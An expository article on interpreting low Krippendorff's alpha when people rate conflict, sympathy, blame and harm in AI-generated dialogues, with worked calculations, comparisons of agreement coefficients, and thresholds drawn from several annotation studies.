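# Low Krippendorff's alpha in ratings of conflict, sympathy, blame and harm: how to interpret it when evaluating AI-generated text

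## What raters are asked to judge, and what their agreement shows

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely several people agree when they rate the same material. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level of chance, and a negative value indicates systematic disagreement. Researchers who evaluate text written by language models use alpha because much of what they want to know depends on human judgment, such as whether a message is hurtful or which character in a generated quarrel is at fault. Alpha is often low on such questions. Careless raters or a badly worded question can produce a low value, but so can attentive raters who see the matter differently, and nobody can tell the cause from the number alone.

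### Ratings without a checkable answer

A rater is a person who judges items, such as single turns of a dialogue or single model responses. Some ratings have an answer that anyone can check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) places identifying the speaker in a video towards the objective end of the range and determining the speaker's intent at the extremely subjective end. If two raters name different speakers, a third person can replay the video and check who was wrong. Raters can also rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one. For example, a person who cannot name the species of a tree in a photo can still reject the label "strawberry".

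Ratings of problematicness, sympathy, blame and harm mostly lack this kind of check. Sympathy is a state of the rater, so one rater may feel sorry for a character while another does not, and both may be reporting accurately. Blame depends on a standard of conduct, and people hold different standards. A rating of harm to a listener is closer to a prediction. In a real conversation someone could ask the listener, but a model-generated dialogue has no real listener. "Problematic" can mean any of these, depending on the definition raters receive.

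A word list or a language model can score thousands of items in minutes, but human readers are still needed to check whether the scores match what readers perceive. Kumar (2025) studied empathy in 200 real conversations where one person shares a personal problem and another offers support, collecting 3,150 ratings from experts, 2,844 from crowd workers and 3,150 from language models. Kumar used the experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark for the models, and considers it more informative than the usual classification scores. The experts generally agreed well, but their agreement varied with how clear, complex and subjective each component of empathy was.

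Alpha is also unreliable for harm ratings when harmful text is rare. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of AI-written counselling dialogues, had experts rank these dialogues against dialogues from other datasets on specificity, the counsellor's competence, authenticity and conversational flow. Alpha was about .70 on most of these. Unsafe sessions were rare, so for safety the paper reports only the percentage of sessions on which the experts reached consensus. This makes agreement on safety, the rating closest to harm, the hardest to compare with other results.

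### Reliability and validity

Alpha measures only inter-rater reliability, which is how closely raters agree when they rate the same items independently. Validity is whether the ratings capture the concept they are meant to capture. Harvey and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, and warn that raters can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way.

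Suppose two raters judge how much each turn of an argument could harm the listener, and both take the question to be about rude language. One turn reads "Damn it, I missed you so much." Both rate it 3 out of 4 because of the swearing. Another reads "Do what you like, I'm used to being alone." Both rate it 1 because the wording is polite. If they agree like this on every turn, percent agreement (the share of rater pairs that gave an item the same rating, with no correction for chance) is 100 and alpha is 1. The ratings measure swearing well but are close to useless as a measure of harm, and no agreement coefficient could reveal this because both raters make the same mistake.

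In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), a study of dispute resolution, three trained raters tried to label the strategies that people used in 25 human disputes, choosing from nine strategies. Their agreement was low. The researchers then showed the raters labels assigned by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked them to mark each one correct or incorrect. On this task every category reached at least .80 on a form of kappa, another agreement coefficient. This is decent evidence that the raters found GPT-4o's labels acceptable, but much weaker evidence that the labels are right. It also doesn't show that the raters had come to agree about the disputes, because a rater who would have chosen one label unprompted may well accept a different one from a model if both are defensible. Harvey and colleagues cite work by He, Naphade and Huang in which people who labelled alongside a language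 model adopted its labels even where they would have chosen otherwise on their own.

A team can also knowingly give up some validity to increase agreement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Speakers in a courtroom constantly interrupt one another, and the raters could not agree whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team switched from rating single sentences to rating longer stretches of text, expecting inter-rater reliability to rise. A claim repeated several times within one stretch then counted only once, although the researcher pointed out that hearing a claim repeatedly affects people more than hearing it once.

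Low agreement does not prove that ratings are invalid, because what it shows depends on the concept being rated. If a study measures how much sympathy each reader feels, raters who answer 1 and 4 can both be right, and persuading them to compromise would make the data worse. But if they are rating how much a remark would hurt a particular listener, at least one of them must be wrong. Many arguments about low alphas arise because people don't specify which kind of judgment the study was meant to measure.

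Alpha between raters doesn't measure retest consistency, which is how consistently the same rater gives the same item the same rating on different occasions. If a rater calls a turn harmless on Monday and very problematic a week later, that rater's disagreement with a colleague is poor evidence of a difference of opinion. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, reported retest consistency.

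Reviewers expect to see agreement between raters. Most of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated it and tried to get it high. Several also said that high agreement does not mean the ratings are correct, but they felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

### A running case: *Words Like Knives*

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) studied how people perceive arguments between relatives, friends and romantic partners. Real arguments of this kind are private and hard to collect, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate 5,772 dialogues, some with open conflict and some without. Most are 10 to 15 turns long. For each dialogue, GPT-4 also wrote two backstories about the relationship, a positive one that makes a chosen character's behaviour easier to understand and a negative one that puts the same character in a worse light.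 In the paper's example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." Depending on the backstory, the mother is either expressing grief or trying to control her daughter.

When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the arguments, they told it to keep the conflict "extremely subtle", confine it to one or two turns from each character, and make both characters responsible for it. For the other conversations, they asked for neutral, ambiguous lines that could mean different things depending on the backstory. The material was therefore designed to be hard to judge, so some disagreement among raters was to be expected. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, most turns even in the arguments contain no attack.

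The human study used 120 conversations, each with two backstories, for a total of 240 versions. The researchers recruited 91 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks; 55 saw only negative backstories and 36 saw only positive ones. Two raters worked independently on each version, producing 480 annotations, each consisting of everything one rater entered for one version. Raters averaged about five conversations each, spending about 17 minutes and earning $3 per conversation.

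Raters first judged the conversation as a whole. They rated how far they sympathised with or related to the character, how understandable the character's way of communicating was, whether the character meant well or ill towards the other character, whether the character was a problematic communicator overall, and whether the dialogue and backstory were believable. They did not rate blame by name, though the questions about intention and problematic communication come close. They then rated how problematic each turn of the dialogue was on a 4-point scale, and said whether it would make the other character feel worse, the same or better. Shen and colleagues report agreement on these two turn-level ratings as follows.

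| Backstory | Rating | Percent agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Turn is problematic (4-point) | .80 | .44 |
| Negative | Emotional impact (3-point) | .79 | .46 |
| Positive | Turn is problematic (4-point) | .78 | .34 |
| Positive | Emotional impact (3-point) | .78 | .42 |

Two raters gave the same answer on roughly four turns in five, and yet no alpha reaches .5. Shen and colleagues call the agreement moderate. One explanation is ruled out by the design: both members of a pair had read the same backstory, so they were not disagreeing because one of them knew something about the relationship that the other did not. (They may of course have drawn different things from it.)

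The lower alphas with positive backstories are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues suggest that raters vary more, or feel some cognitive dissonance, when conflict breaks out in a relationship that is supposed to be good. This is plausible but untested, and because the two conditions used different raters, the gap could also come from differences between the groups. On problematicness, raters disagreed about 22 percent of turns with positive backstories and 20 percent with negative ones. That small increase cannot explain the whole drop in alpha from .44 to .34. The rest must come from wider gaps between raters' answers or from the correction for chance. It would help to know how heavily the calculation weighted a disagreement between 1 and 4 compared with one between 1 and 2, but Shen and colleagues do not say.

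Raters agreed even less consistently on what kind of remark a turn contained. When two raters agreed on whether a turn was problematic, Shen and colleagues also compared the types of communication each had ticked. They used F1, which here measures the overlap between two raters' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Moralistic judgment (remarks that label the other person as bad or wrong) scored .624 with negative backstories and .648 with positive ones. Talk of what somebody "deserves", the rarest of the problematic types, scored .245 and .042 respectively.

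The level of agreement between raters doesn't establish whether the problematicness ratings are valid. Shen and colleagues define a problematic turn as one with potential harm towards the listener, but when they gave language models the same 4-point scale, they asked them to assess overall tone and potential harm together. A turn can be harmful without sounding harsh, as with a threat in a gentle voice. If the human raters relied on tone, they could have agreed far better than they did and still have missed the harm.

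The table covers only the turn-level ratings. Raters judged sympathy once per conversation, and Shen and colleagues report no alpha for it, nor for understandability or intention. For believability they report a free-marginal kappa of .68, which they chose because the ratings were imbalanced and which is not comparable with the alphas. The missing alpha for sympathy matters because the backstories shifted that rating most. The .44 and .34 don't show how well raters agreed on sympathy, because they come from a different question, asked about turns rather than whole conversations.

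Shen and colleagues also averaged each pair's problematicness ratings into a single reference label, then scored three language models against these labels. Anyone who wants to rely on those scores, or to collect similar ratings, needs to know whether an alpha of .34 or .44 is low for this kind of judgment, why the raters disagreed if it is, and what one can still conclude from their ratings.

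## Computing Krippendorff's alpha, and why it can be low when raters mostly agree

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes alpha as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The numerator, $D_o$, is how much the raters actually disagreed (observed disagreement). The denominator, $D_e$, is how much they would disagree if all their ratings were randomly reassigned to the items (expected disagreement). If observed disagreement is half of expected disagreement, alpha is .5. Percent agreement reflects only $D_o$, whereas $D_e$ depends on which ratings the raters used and how often. This is how Shen and colleagues could find agreement on four turns in five and still get an alpha of .44.

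### Ten items and two raters

Krippendorff's smallest example has two raters, Meg and Owen, who each give ten items a 0 or a 1.

| Meg's rating | Owen's rating | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

The two raters match on six items and differ on four, so percent agreement is 60. The next step is to build a coincidence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of ratings occurs on the same item. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so the matrix counts each item's pair twice, once in each order. Item 1 adds one 0–1 pair and one 1–0 pair, and item 2 adds two 1–1 pairs. The five items that both raters marked 0 add ten 0–0 pairs.

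| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **1** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The totals show that Meg and Owen together used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Eight of the 20 pairs are mismatches, so $D_o$ is .40. $D_e$ is the chance that two ratings differ when one is drawn at random from the 20 and another from the remaining 19. The chance of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and the chance of a 1 and then a 0 is the same, so $D_e$ is .442. Alpha is 1 − .400/.442, or .095.

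In other words, shuffled ratings would have matched on about 56 percent of items, and Meg and Owen managed 60.

### More raters and missing ratings

Alpha is popular partly because it can be computed when some ratings are missing, as they usually are when crowd workers do the rating. Krippendorff's larger example has four raters, twelve items and five categories, with seven of the 48 possible ratings missing.

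| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Rater C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

Item 12 has only one rating, so there is nothing to compare it with, and excluding it leaves 40 usable ratings. On every other item, each rating forms a pair with each of the others, and each pair counts for 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of ratings the item received. Item 2, with ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 2, has twelve ordered pairs that count for a third each. They add 2 to the 2–2 cell of the matrix, 1 to the 2–3 cell and 1 to the 3–2 cell, for a total of 4. Without this weighting, an item with four ratings would add 12 to the matrix, while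 an item with two ratings would add only 2.

A missing rating therefore counts neither as agreement nor as disagreement. This is harmless if ratings are missing by accident, but if raters tend to skip items they find hard to judge, alpha will make them look more consistent than they are.

In this example the mismatches add up to 8 out of 40, so $D_o$ is .20. $D_e$ is .78, because the raters spread their ratings over five categories and shuffled ratings would seldom match. Alpha is .743, but with only twelve items this estimate is imprecise. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) gives a 95 percent confidence interval from .42 to 1 when only the items are treated as a sample, and from .31 to 1 when the raters are too. The wider interval is the relevant one for estimating how well a new group of raters would agree.

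### How much each disagreement counts

Alpha's difference function sets how much a disagreement between two ratings counts. The calculation above used the nominal function, which is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. This suits unordered categories, such as types of remark. But on a 4-point scale of how problematic a turn is, it counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as much as one between 1 and 4.

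The interval function squares the difference between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 1, between 1 and 3 as 4, and between 1 and 4 as 9. The function assumes that the steps of the scale are equally large, which is hard to defend for a scale running from "not problematic" to "very problematic".

The ordinal function assumes only that the ratings have an order. It measures the distance between two ratings by how many ratings the raters gave in that stretch of the scale, counting half of those at each end, and then squares the result. In the four-rater data, the usable ratings include nine 1s and thirteen 2s, so the distance from 1 to 2 is 4.5 + 6.5 = 11. There are only five 4s and three 5s, so the distance from 4 to 5 is 4. After squaring, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts 121 and one between 4 and 5 counts 16. (The size of these numbers doesn't matter, because the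 same function applies to $D_o$ and $D_e$.)

Krippendorff ran the same 40 ratings through all three functions:

| Difference function | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Nominal | .743 |
| Ordinal | .815 |
| Interval | .849 |

Alpha rises because most of the raters' disagreements are between neighbouring ratings, as on items 2 and 8, whereas shuffled ratings would often pair a 1 with a 4 or 5. The gap can be much larger. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) describe five raters who read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how the challenger came across, on a 4-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was .48 with the nominal function and .76 with the ordinal one.

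Taking distance into account can also lower alpha. Suppose two raters use a 4-point scale on 100 items and agree on 80 of them, 20 at each point. On the other 20 items, ten disagreements are between 1 and 2 and ten are between 3 and 4. Nominal alpha is .73 and interval alpha is .92. If instead ten disagreements are between 1 and 4 and ten are between 2 and 3, each rating is as common as before and nominal alpha is still .73, but interval alpha falls to .60.

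Researchers should therefore choose the function to fit the scale, preferably before they see the results, and report which one they used. They can't rely on software to make this choice. For example, *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistics language R, has several functions built in and lets users define their own.

### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is how often each rating occurs in the whole data set. Suppose two raters label 100 messages harmless or harmful and disagree about 20 of them. Here are two ways this could happen, with alpha calculated using the nominal function.

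| | Ratings equally common | Mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmless | 40 | 75 |
| Both raters say harmful | 40 | 5 |
| Raters disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Total "harmless" ratings | 100 | 170 |
| Total "harmful" ratings | 100 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 80 | 80 |
| Expected disagreement | .50 | .26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .60 | .22 |

When 170 of the 200 ratings are "harmless", randomly shuffled ratings would match on 74 percent of messages, so agreement on 80 percent is only a modest improvement over chance.

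The drop in alpha reflects a real difference in how well the raters agree about which messages are harmful. If the two ratings are equally common and one rater calls a message harmful, the other does so 80 percent of the time. If most ratings are "harmless", the other does so only 33 percent of the time. In the second case, at least one rater found harm in 25 messages, but both found it in only five. Nearly all of their agreement is on messages that both rated harmless. A team that wants to use the ratings to find harmful messages should be worried by this, and percent agreement alone would not reveal the problem.

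When nearly all ratings are the same, alpha can depend on one or two items. Suppose two raters both call 99 messages harmless and disagree about one more. Percent agreement is 99%, but alpha is exactly 0. If both raters call that last message harmful, alpha is 1. If they call all 100 messages harmless, alpha is undefined, because the formula divides by $D_e$, which is 0. This last case is easy to get wrong, and *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on a program that calculates agreement coefficients, at first gave alpha as 1. A correction followed in 2009.

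### What the published figures imply for the simulated arguments

Shen and colleagues report agreement of .80 and an alpha of .44 for problematicness with negative backstories. If both figures treat the ratings as nominal, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is .20 and the expected disagreement $D_e$ is about .36, so chance agreement is about .64. If the raters had used all four points of the scale equally often, chance agreement would have been .25, and the same observed agreement of .80 would have given an alpha of about .73.

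With four categories, chance agreement of .64 means that one point on the scale received roughly 76 to 80 percent of all ratings. This was presumably the mildest point, since GPT-4 was told to confine the conflict to one or two turns per character. If so, the ratings resembled those in the "mostly harmless" column above.

For positive backstories, where agreement was .78 and alpha was lower at .34, the same calculation gives chance agreement of about .67. If chance agreement had stayed at .64, the extra disagreement alone would have lowered alpha to about .38. So a little over half of the drop from .44 to .34 would come from raters disagreeing more often, and the rest from more lopsided ratings. This split is rough because the published figures are rounded.

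These conclusions are conditional because Shen and colleagues do not state their difference function, or whether their percent agreement gives any credit for near misses. If they used an ordinal or interval function, we cannot calculate chance agreement from the two figures in this way, and wide gaps between raters' scores could account for more of the low alpha.

The believability ratings show how much the choice of coefficient matters. The .68 for these imbalanced ratings is a free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of categories, however often raters use each one. With exact agreement of .80 on a 4-point scale, this kappa would be .73. The problematicness ratings may have been just as imbalanced, so the difference between their .44 and the .68 for believability is poor evidence that raters agreed more about believability.

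### Scott's pi and the two kappas

Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa all correct percent agreement for chance, using

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ is chance agreement. Scott's pi is for two raters and calculates $P_e$ from their pooled ratings, much as alpha does. Cohen's kappa is also for two raters but keeps their habits separate. For Meg and Owen, it multiplies Meg's share of 0s by Owen's share of 0s, does the same for the 1s, and adds the results. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters and, despite its name, is an extension of Scott's pi.

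James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language researchers, calls alpha "mathematically equivalent" to Cohen's kappa for two raters and nominal data with nothing missing. This is a mistake. As Hayes and Krippendorff explain, alpha in this case approaches Scott's pi as the number of ratings grows. The exact relation, with n as the number of ratings, is

$$1 - \alpha = (1 - \pi)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

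Meg and Owen's ratings give a pi of .048, a kappa of .091 and an alpha of .095. Alpha is closer to kappa here only because there are so few items. If the same ten items were repeated ten times, alpha would fall to .052, while pi and kappa would not change.

The distinction matters most when one rater is stricter than the other. If the same rater said "harmful" in all 20 disagreements over the "mostly harmless" messages, alpha would remain .22, but Cohen's kappa would rise from .22 to .27, because raters who use "harmful" at different rates would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw in kappa, since a consistent difference in strictness is itself a form of unreliability and shouldn't raise the score.

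Alpha and Fleiss' kappa can differ for another reason when there are more than two raters and some ratings are missing. For the four-rater data, Gwet gets a Fleiss' kappa of .761, compared with an alpha of .743. Gwet's calculation averages agreement over items, whereas alpha gives more weight to items with more ratings. All three items on which raters disagreed had four ratings, so they count for more in alpha.

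### Coefficients that treat chance differently

Alpha has many alternatives. Hayes and Krippendorff cite a count of 43 measures for nominal data alone, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data sets. Two alternatives are worth knowing because prevalence affects them differently than it affects alpha.

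Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S assumes that every category is equally likely by chance, as free-marginal kappa does. It therefore depends on the number of categories but not on their prevalence. Agreement of 80 percent gives an S of .60 on a 2-point scale and .73 on a 4-point scale, even if no rater uses the two extra points. Hayes and Krippendorff reject S for this reason.

Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumptions that raters guess only occasionally and that uneven ratings are a sign of less guessing. For two categories, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings in one of them. It is .50 when the categories are equally common and falls as one becomes more common than the other. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales. The coefficients for the 100 messages are as follows.

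| Coefficient | Ratings equally common | Mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | .60 | .22 |
| Scott's pi | .60 | .22 |
| Cohen's kappa | .60 to .62 | .22 to .27 |
| Bennett's S | .60 | .60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .60 | .73 |

AC1 isn't neutral about prevalence either. It goes up as the ratings become more lopsided.

Ratings of AI-written fiction show the same split between coefficients. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three raters judged 200 very short stories, 150 of them by language models, on 3-point scales. Raters agreed about 80 percent of the time on logic, meaning whether a story was free of contradictions, yet kappa was only .18. They agreed 78 percent of the time on whether its events were rationally connected, but kappa was .41. (The percentages seem to include partial credit for near misses, since 77.92 percent of 600 pairs is not a whole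 number.) Most stories were rated as logical, with an average of 2.7 out of 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the low kappa for logic to this skew and also report an AC2 of .76.

The paper is probably right that prevalence lowered alpha, but prevalence isn't the only problem. One rater found 27 percent of the 200 stories illogical and another found 4.5 percent, so the two must have given opposite answers on at least 45 stories. On average, a rater's logic scores also correlated at only .24 with the median of the other two raters' scores, compared with .46 for rational connection. Anyone who saw only the AC2 of .76 would wrongly conclude that the raters largely agreed about which stories were illogical.

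### Is the prevalence effect a flaw?

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as a paradox of Cohen's kappa, which can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Gwet argues that the objection applies equally to every coefficient that estimates chance agreement from the overall frequency of each rating, including alpha. Zhao, Liu and Deng added many more paradoxes and abnormalities in 2013, and complaints about both kappa and alpha have grown since then, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators*.

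Gwet's main argument is that chance agreement should not be calculated as though every rating were random. When raters read 100 messages and find most of them harmless, at most a small part of their ratings could match by luck. On this view, alpha is too low when most of the material really is harmless.

Krippendorff replies that data with little variation contain little evidence that raters can tell items apart. In his account, alpha is 0 when raters cannot distinguish between items, or when their ratings are as good as random. Raters who say "harmless" almost every time may be excellent judges of harm, but they have rated few items that would test this.

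Krippendorff's argument is stronger when the purpose is to find out which items are harmful. If two raters each mark a random 15 percent of the messages as harmful without reading them, they will agree on about 74.5 percent of messages. Alpha will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about .66, not far below the .73 in the table. Gwet is right that attentive raters don't behave like this, but a researcher also needs to find out whether the raters were attentive.

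The critics have a point about how people read low values. If harmful items are very rare, an alpha near 0 mostly means that the data are uninformative, and does not prove that raters cannot recognise harm. The obvious remedy is more varied material. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff asks for a sample large enough to represent the diversity of what is being studied. Hayes and Krippendorff also want the sample to be random, or close to it. Meeting both demands takes a lot of rating when harm is rare. If one turn in 50 is harmful, a random sample of 100 turns will contain about two. A team could instead add harmful turns deliberately, which would be a much better test of whether raters recognise harm, but alpha would then describe the enriched sample and not the original data.

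An easier step is to publish how often raters used each rating, along with separate agreement figures for each category, which Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed. For the "mostly harmless" messages, agreement is 88 percent on "harmless" and 33 percent on "harmful". These figures show where the raters agreed and where they didn't, without the need to define chance agreement.

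## Judging whether a value is low: thresholds and comparable studies

The alpha of .44 for problematic turns in *Words Like Knives* is "moderate" on one widely used scale, but too low to support even a tentative conclusion by another common standard. Both can be true because the first describes the level of agreement and the second sets a minimum for using the data.

### Krippendorff's minimum and Landis and Koch's labels

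Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least .800, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between .667 and .800. Raters disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance when alpha is .800, a third as much when it is .667, and more than half as much when it is .44.

Krippendorff's advice on minimum alpha values is for researchers who turn texts into data and draw conclusions from the data. Readers of such a study usually see only the results, so they need some assurance that other raters would have produced similar data. Krippendorff bases the minimum alpha on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. Ratings used in a legal decision therefore need a higher minimum than ratings for an exploratory study. The figures .800 and .667 are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics of alpha.

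The verbal labels come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch.

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to .20 | Slight |
| .21 to .40 | Fair |
| .41 to .60 | Moderate |
| .61 to .80 | Substantial |
| .81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch devised the labels for kappa, to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. A label roughly indicates where a value lies between chance and perfect agreement, but not whether the ratings are good enough for a particular purpose. In *Words Like Knives*, three of the four turn-level alphas are "moderate" and the fourth, .34, is "fair", but all four are far below .667.

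The labels are still used as a pass mark. According to Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, journals typically expect a kappa or alpha of at least .6, which is roughly where "substantial" begins. A study with an alpha of .62 would meet that expectation but fall short of Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. James notes that not all researchers accept the labels' boundaries. The choice of difference function can also change a study's label, as it does for the newspaper ratings described by Hayes and Krippendorff, which move from "moderate" to "substantial".

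Some teams set their own minimum. *HEART-felt Narratives* (Shen, Mire and colleagues, 2024) studied how the style of a personal story affects readers' empathy. Two expert raters judged 12 elements of style in 50 stories, with alphas from .04 to .49, and the team dropped the elements with alphas below .2. A minimum of .667 would have excluded all 12. Vividness of emotion, with an alpha of .21, was kept and led to one of the main findings, that stories with more vivid emotions evoked more empathy. A slightly stricter cutoff would have removed this finding from the paper, though it may well be right, since random error in a rating tends to hide a relationship rather than create one.

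### Values for similar judgments

Other studies of subjective judgments give some idea of what raters usually achieve.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) had three professional copy-editors look for "slop", meaning low-quality writing that seems to come from AI. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) asked which of two story summaries was more similar to a third. *SQUARE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) had Korean crowd workers judge whether a language model's reply to a sensitive question was acceptable, meaning harmless without being evasive. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) recruited 170 people, mostly through Facebook groups, to answer questions about Icelandic blog comments.

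| Study | Judgment | Scale | Raters per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Words Like Knives*, 2025 | How problematic a turn is | 4-point | 2 | .34 and .44 |
| Shaib and colleagues, 2025 | Which faults of "slop" a text has | Any number of labels | 3 | .37 to .44 |
| Hatzel and colleagues, 2026 | Which of two stories is more like a third | Choice of two | 2 or more | .33 |
| *HEART-felt Narratives*, 2024 | How far a story shows each element of style | Graded | 2 | .04 to .49 |
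| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable | Yes, no or cannot decide | 3 | .30 |
| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2025 | Whether a comment is hate speech | Yes or no | 2 or more | .61 |
| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2025 | Whether a comment is toxic | Yes or no | 2 or more | .52 |

The older figures that Wong and colleagues cite are similar, at .2 to .4 for the toxicity of online discussions and .3 to .5 for users' preferences and satisfaction. By these standards, .44 is ordinary for a subjective judgment and .34 is towards the lower end.

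None of the studies in the table had raters judge who was to blame. The closest judgments are probably those of a person's character, and *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) reports agreement on how sentences portray politicians and social groups. Alpha for trust was .67 when the sentence was about Donald Trump, .61 for Hillary Clinton and .50 for Barack Obama. For groups such as women or environmentalists, no alpha exceeded .41 on any dimension. The paper attributes this difference to raters sharing a clearer picture of one famous person than of a varied group. If so, raters might agree less about characters in a generated quarrel, whom they know only from the text, than about public figures.

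The figures in the table are only roughly comparable. Hatzel and colleagues' raters agreed on 67 percent of items. They chose the two answers about equally often, so they would have agreed on about 51 percent by chance, which gives an alpha of .33. In *Words Like Knives*, raters agreed on 78 percent of turns with positive backstories, but alpha was almost the same, at .34, probably because one rating was so common that raters would often have agreed by chance.

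The alpha for slop needs even more care. It gives partial credit when two raters choose overlapping sets of faults. When the same copy-editors judged only whether each text was slop, Cohen's kappa ranged from −.12 to .11 across pairs of raters. Yet between 64 and 80 percent of the passages they highlighted, depending on the pair, overlapped with the other rater's. They could largely agree on where the writing was bad and still disagree on whether the whole text was slop. Raters who judge a quarrel might likewise agree on which remarks were hurtful but disagree on whether the character is a problematic communicator.

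Researchers often defend a low alpha by pointing out that similar studies had low values too, as *HEART-felt Narratives* does. This is a reasonable response to the concern that the raters were unusually careless. But it doesn't make a wrong conclusion less harmful, and the ratings across a whole field can be too unreliable for their intended use.

### The same question with harder items

Lee and colleagues collected their ratings in three rounds. They used HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, to write sensitive questions based on news headlines, then acceptable and unacceptable replies. In the first round, they did not select replies for difficulty. Before each later round, they trained a classifier on the labels they had so far and chose new replies on which its predictions fluctuated most during training, because easy examples would have improved it little.

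In these rounds, Lee and colleagues hoped to find replies that were hard for the classifier but not for people, so they showed HyperCLOVA only examples on which all three raters had agreed. Alpha still fell from .51 to .28 over the rounds, and the share of replies on which all three raters agreed fell from 68 to 46 percent.

Lee and colleagues describe no change in the question, so the harder replies are the most likely cause, although some raters may also have changed or grown tired. The overall alpha of .30 is close to the final .28 because 71 percent of the rated replies came from the last round. If the study had ended after the first round, Lee and colleagues would have reported "moderate" agreement on the same question.

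Alpha therefore depends on the items rated as well as the task. Hatzel and colleagues also selected difficult items, keeping only comparisons on which two language models disagreed, so their .33 probably understates how much people agree about story similarity in general. Even without deliberate selection, some items divide raters more than others. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded mouse movements while three people compared each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Agreement was lower where raters read for longer and moved more often between the prompt and the replies, which the researchers interpret as a sign of uncertainty.

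Any comparison of alpha values with *Words Like Knives* has to account for its dialogues, which were designed to be hard to judge. A study of open insults might get a much higher alpha even with the same raters and 4-point scale, because open insults are easier to judge.

### Recognising sympathy and feeling it

The Icelandic study reports two conflicting sets of alphas. In their text, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues give .83 for sympathy, .24 for fear and .07 for mansplaining, which here means a man's patronising explanation to a woman, but their results table gives .53, .43 and .28. For sympathy, .83 would meet Krippendorff's standard for reliance, while .53 is too low even for tentative conclusions. The table is probably the safer source, since it also gives the number of comments behind each value, and the text may describe an earlier version of the data.

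These raters had a different task from those in *Words Like Knives*. They said whether a comment contained sympathy, defined as compassion, pity or understanding of another person's situation. They could judge this from the wording without feeling sympathy themselves. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues add that Icelanders tend to use *samúð*, the word in the question, for condolences after a death. If raters understood it that way, they were mostly looking for condolences, which are a familiar kind of message.

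In *Words Like Knives*, by contrast, raters reported their own sympathy, which can differ even between people who interpret the words the same way. *HEART-felt Narratives* surveyed 2,624 readers and found that empathy for the same story varied widely, depending partly on how empathetic the readers generally were and whether they had had similar experiences.

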